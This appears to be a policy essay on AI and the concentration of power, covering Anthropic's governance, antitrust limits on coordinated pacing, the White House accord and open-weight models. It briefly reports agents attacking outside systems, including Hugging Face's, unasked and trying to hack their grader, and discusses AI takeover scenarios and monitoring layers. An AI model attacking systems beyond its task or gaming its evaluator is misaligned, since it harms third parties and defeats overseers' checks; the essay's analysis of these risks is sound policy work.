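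The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The United States is at the other extreme, since income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than 80% of federal revenue.

Paying everyone an income from AI profits would prevent poverty but wouldn't restore people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues think it could even weaken that influence further, because citizens would rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

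This version gives little support to the claim that concentration is the problem, because competition drives the replacement of people. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army may fall behind a rival. Ten competing AI developers might bring about this replacement faster than a monopolist would. Power could also end up with the AI systems themselves rather than with a small group of people. Korinek and Vipra see more of a role for competition policy. They expect that if the market for systems that could do any mental work is concentrated, whoever controls those systems will gain unprecedented power, although they call the scenario speculative.

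Some cases don't fit the comparison with oil states. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet few politicians dare to offend them. One reply is that pensioners live in a state that still needs their children's work, and no country has tried to remain a democracy while needing hardly anyone's work. That is fair, but it also means there is no direct evidence that democracy would fail in those conditions.

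Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat technology as developing on its own while society slides towards disaster without resisting, and that their feedback loops only make matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to walk through. American voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot in November 2026, which fits his view better than it fits a scenario in which society declines without resisting.

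Resistance might come too late, though. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so a movement that waited until AI had replaced its members would have lost its main source of leverage. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict, which might redirect AI development or do serious damage of its own.

### Who would give the orders inside a company

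If a company had an AI workforce, its power would belong to whoever could direct that workforce. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes in unusual detail who controls the company. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but gave buyers very little control.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single special share, held by a company that seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. The special share has no right to profits, so the founders can give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged, without losing control. If most of the seven can't agree, the share votes in the same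 proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder.

Anthropic's business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold mostly non-voting shares. The companies that supply its chips may have a lot of practical leverage over it but have little formal power.

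Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to protect the company's mission, elect four of the seven directors. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders elect the other three directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). But when the trust fills one particular seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore count on only three seats, the same number as the founders.

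Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Outsiders also can't tell how secure the trust is. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing it isn't public and presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve it.

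All these rules concern who can appoint and dismiss the people in charge. They barely address who can give instructions to an unreleased model, or who would find out. Directors can't object to something that nobody has reported. Recording how staff use the most capable models, and requiring two people to approve sensitive uses, might therefore do more to prevent a seizure of power than creating another class of shares.

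OpenAI's history shows that formal control can fail even when a board acts. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, and their departure would have left the board little to control.

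The OpenAI revolt is a small example of rulers depending on the people under them, though the staff used their power to restore a leader rather than restrain one. AI could end that dependence, because a developer whose models did most of its research could let 700 people leave. Mowshowitz says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it. If such AI replaced most of Anthropic's staff, there might be few employees left to cast the vote that the company's rules give them.

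### Armies, rivals and refusals

States have overwhelming physical force, and data centres are large buildings that depend on the power grid. If a company tried to act against a government, the police could cut off its electricity. This is a very good reason to doubt that a developer could take over a country by itself while people still staff the army. But the state's physical force gives no protection against military AI systems secretly built to serve a particular person or group. It also gives no protection against a president who already commands the army, which makes the danger from governments harder to dismiss than the danger from companies.

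Governments also adopt technology slowly. The US Navy needs at least three years to move a single system to another cloud provider, and replacing soldiers would require robots, factories to build them and years of testing. This delay gives legislatures time to set rules, such as a minimum number of people in any chain of command that can use force at home. Kulveit and colleagues reply that military competition pushes countries to adopt AI sooner than they would like. A war could greatly shorten the delay, so it is safer to treat slow adoption as time to prepare than as lasting protection.

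Rival developers with similar models could help expose or resist an attempted takeover, but only if they were willing and if the people who would resist, such as judges, legislators and journalists, had access to the rivals' models. Competition is a weaker protection if AI speeds up AI research and one developer's lead grows from weeks to a year.

Open-weight models give some protection against exclusive access, since nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. But a newspaper with one eight-chip server could run only about 400 copies, while a large developer could run millions. The newspaper could use its copies to search for flaws in its own security or check a government's claims, but it couldn't match the work of a whole ministry.

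Developers can also train models to refuse to help with abuses of power. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under it, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If such training worked reliably, AI could make abuses of power harder, because every copy of the model would refuse, whereas a leader who relies on people can keep looking for someone who will obey.

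But the company that trains a model to refuse can also train a version that doesn't, and governments want models that refuse less, as the Pentagon's draft contract with OpenAI showed. It may also be hard for a model to tell whether an order is legitimate, since even officials and courts often disagree about that. People could die if a model refused lawful orders in an emergency. Refusals would be a much stronger check if outside auditors could confirm that the model in use was the one the developer had tested, and if no single person could change it.

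A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would also have to trust the AI completely, because too few people would be left to check its work or take over if it failed. Current training methods can't guarantee that a model has the goals its developer intended. The ruler might therefore come to depend on systems that no one fully understands, and lose power to them. A sensible ruler would hesitate, though one who expected a rival to act first might not.

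## Whether spreading AI more widely would be safer

Competitors, journalists and legislators with capable AI of their own could help expose someone who tried to seize power with it. But spreading AI that widely would also give it to criminals and careless developers. Premise 5, that concentration is worse than the feasible alternatives, depends on which danger is greater and whether a policy can reduce one without increasing the other.

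Having more AI developers makes it more likely that one of them causes a disaster, but also more likely that competitors expose a developer that abuses its power. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and 64% with 50. Now suppose the head of one developer is secretly using its models to gain power, and each competitor independently has a 20% chance of discovering this and telling the public. Four competitors would expose the abuse 59% of the time, and 49 almost certainly would. The second calculation is less realistic, because outsiders see little of how a company uses its unreleased models, and 49 small companies might all miss the same thing.

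### The cases for few and for many

Having few developers makes inspection easier. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, so a government could place a team of them in each of five companies but not in each of 500. Spies would also have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from.

Competition may push developers to skip safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He wants the existing companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He doesn't ask for fewer companies, but such an agreement is much easier among five than among 50.

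Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue for the opposite arrangement, with thousands of specialised models in place of a few general ones. Independent "judge" models would rate the others for accuracy, legality or bias, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable model. They appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is right more often than a single judge if each is right more than half the time. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and three judges with identical errors are no better than one. Whoever ran the most popular router would also decide which developers got customers. (Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells routers.)

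Both sides think racing makes developers careless, but they disagree about what causes the race. Quirke and his co-authors blame the expectation that the winner will take nearly the whole market. Suppose skipping a month of tests raises a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points. Skipping them is then worth $50 billion if the prize is a $1 trillion market, but only $500 million if it is a $10 billion niche. Splitting the market into niches could therefore reduce the pressure to race, while adding competitors for the same prize could increase it.

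The Trump administration has mostly welcomed the race. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, as saying that the country is "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" whose models keep overtaking each other. Customers benefit from this competition, but Amodei wants to reduce the pressure it creates.

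### What the companies asked for

The argument became a practical dispute in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. That summer, the industry was also dealing with an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their work.

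Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the developer kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and pace. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

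The companies argue for coordination on the grounds that a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and Anthropic's lead in November lasted only eight days. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference may roughly reflect how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be alone, though strict rules are also easier to propose than to adopt. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to do much harm.

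### What American law already allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn with little inquiry agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A good motive doesn't excuse an unreasonable restraint. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

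AI developers can still work together to publish safety methods, write technical standards and lobby for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. A developer can also decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI did in September when it halted the release of a model over safety concerns. A joint promise not to train or release a new model before a certain date would be much riskier, because it would limit what competitors offer their customers.

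Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter even useful cooperation such as joint testing. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for such cooperation, or copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The president can already use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, but officials have to approve and monitor what the participants do.

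How much an exemption would permit depends on its wording. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, defines unauthorised access to include stealing a model's parameters, planting a backdoor, and *distillation*, which here means systematically querying a model to copy its abilities. An exemption built on these definitions would suit sharing warnings about attacks better than agreeing to slow down. But distillation is one way for smaller developers to catch up cheaply, so joint action against it could protect the leading developers' position as well as their security.

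An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) shows how a narrower exemption for sharing information could work. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. The company still couldn't fix prices, divide up customers, join a boycott or exchange information about costs.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. The Trump administration, which agrees with them about little else in AI policy, dismissed the request as "moat-digging". There are good reasons for suspicion. Most of the cooperation that would make models safer is already legal, and a joint slowdown would cost customers money. If the price of a given level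 of ability would otherwise halve each year, entirely because of new models, a three-month delay by every developer would leave prices about 19% higher than they would have been (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). The increase would be larger if prices were falling faster. A committee of leading developers that decided how fast AI advanced would also hold a great deal of political power.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A freeze would suit the leader, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favourably. They may share Amodei's fears, or they may simply want the leader to slow down, as anyone behind would. Anthropic also accepted delays that bind nobody else, which is hard to explain if the proposal was a ruse to protect its lead.

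An exemption may not be necessary. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on both AI that improves AI and the overall pace of development. Companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, and elected officials would set the limits. This legislation would answer Hanley and Rao much better than an exemption would, but Congress would have to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

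### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
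- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers limits the speed of development or requires a company to report to the government or the public. Outside auditors could find an abuse, but they would report it to the company's board. The accord also leaves out the employee-like access that Amodei proposed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

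Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in it. The accord allows for later laws, but on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that developers were "moving together as one", which could raise antitrust concerns. The published text gives them no legal protection, and states or private companies could sue even if the Justice Department chose not to. The companies evidently thought they could discuss safety without an exemption, which supports Hanley and Rao. But they may also have felt safer because the president had signed, and relying on his goodwill for protection gives him leverage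 over them.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's signatories as American, so developers elsewhere made no promises under it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller American developers had already complained in August about a voluntary framework for reviewing models, which the government had agreed with large companies and kept private. A small group of companies is easier to regulate, but the group and its regulator can also more easily make arrangements that nobody else can examine.

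### Who could stop an abuse

Four arrangements can be compared by who could stop the people in charge from abusing AI, and who could stop an ordinary user from doing harm with it.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the people in charge | Who could stop a harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| A few regulated companies | Regulators, courts, staff and competitors | The developer, by closing the account |
| A nationalised project | Courts, the legislature and staff | The government |
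| An international project | Member governments with a veto | The project's managers |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can refuse a new version, but nobody can recall old ones | The police or the victim's own defences |

Regulated private companies face the most potential checks, but a regulator can act only on what it knows. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Congress had still not passed a general law for frontier models by December, so such regulation exists mainly in a few states.

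A nationalised project would answer to voters, at least in principle, and would end the commercial race inside the country. But it would remove a check that worked in 2026, when Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms only because it was a separate company. If failed developers were turned into national laboratories, as has been proposed, the laboratories would need strong protection against presidential interference to preserve that check. Congress tried something similar in 1946, when it gave control of nuclear energy to a civilian commission with its own congressional committee. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. A government that owned its country's best AI developer would have the same conflict of interest.

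An international project could require several governments to approve each new model or military use, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the project to seize power. The country that hosted the data centres could still take them over, unless the project spread its computing power so that no single site was enough. Persuading governments to join is a bigger problem. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because America was leading. An international project may well be the safest of the four alternatives, but it isn't feasible yet, as premise 5 requires.

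### The costs of open-weight models

Open-weight models protect users from being cut off by a supplier, but they give criminals the same protection. The developer of a closed model can watch for users who are planning attacks and close their accounts. No developer can do that to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and that person can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Attackers could combine cheap open-weight models with automated hacking tools, which might let a small group attack many more targets at once.

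A ban on open-weight models would remove only part of this danger, because attackers can also exploit closed models by using stolen accounts or disguising their purpose. The attack on Hugging Face came from a leading developer's own agents, not from criminals with a downloaded model.

Wide access could become more dangerous as models improve. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by three to six months, anyone could download a model with comparable abilities soon afterwards. A closed developer could use that interval to help others repair their systems, which is a good reason to delay releasing the most dangerous models, but not to ban open-weight models in general.

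Wider access can also make users dependent on another country instead. In a November report, Republican House chairs called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

This dependence is weaker than reliance on a rented model, but a Chinese developer can still stop publishing new versions, and it could have hidden harmful behaviour in the old ones. The chairs' estimate also seems long compared with the seven months the Pentagon took to replace Claude. The estimate is more plausible for thousands of companies that have built a model into their products without keeping good records of where they used it.

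### Spreading access without spreading control

*Access* to AI is the ability to use it, while *control* is the ability to decide how a model behaves, who may use it and when it stops running. More than a billion people use AI, but nearly all of them have no control over it. On the day of the accord, the Trump administration also launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people with government services. It could make passports much easier to get, but it gives citizens no say over what the government does with AI.

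Open-weight models spread more control, because anyone who downloads one can modify it and decide when to run it, but they don't spread the chips needed to run them. Gahntz recommends measures that would help in most of his four scenarios for the AI market, including attaching conditions to public spending on AI. For example, a government that pays for a data centre could reserve part of it for universities and small companies. This would give them some control over computing power without the release of any dangerous model.

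It's also possible to spread control over AI without spreading access to it, which would avoid giving criminals a new tool. Evaluators working inside a developer can examine a model that the public can't download. A law could require a judge's approval before an agency used AI to search citizens' records, or the consent of two independent bodies before a developer changed the limits on a military model.

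Premise 5 is therefore hard to defend if the alternative is releasing every model or putting all the developers under one president, but much easier if the alternative is a few developers whose most dangerous decisions need outside approval. Parts of that arrangement are feasible, since Anthropic has already let evaluators in. But evaluators who can only report an abuse still need a court or legislature willing to act before it's too late.
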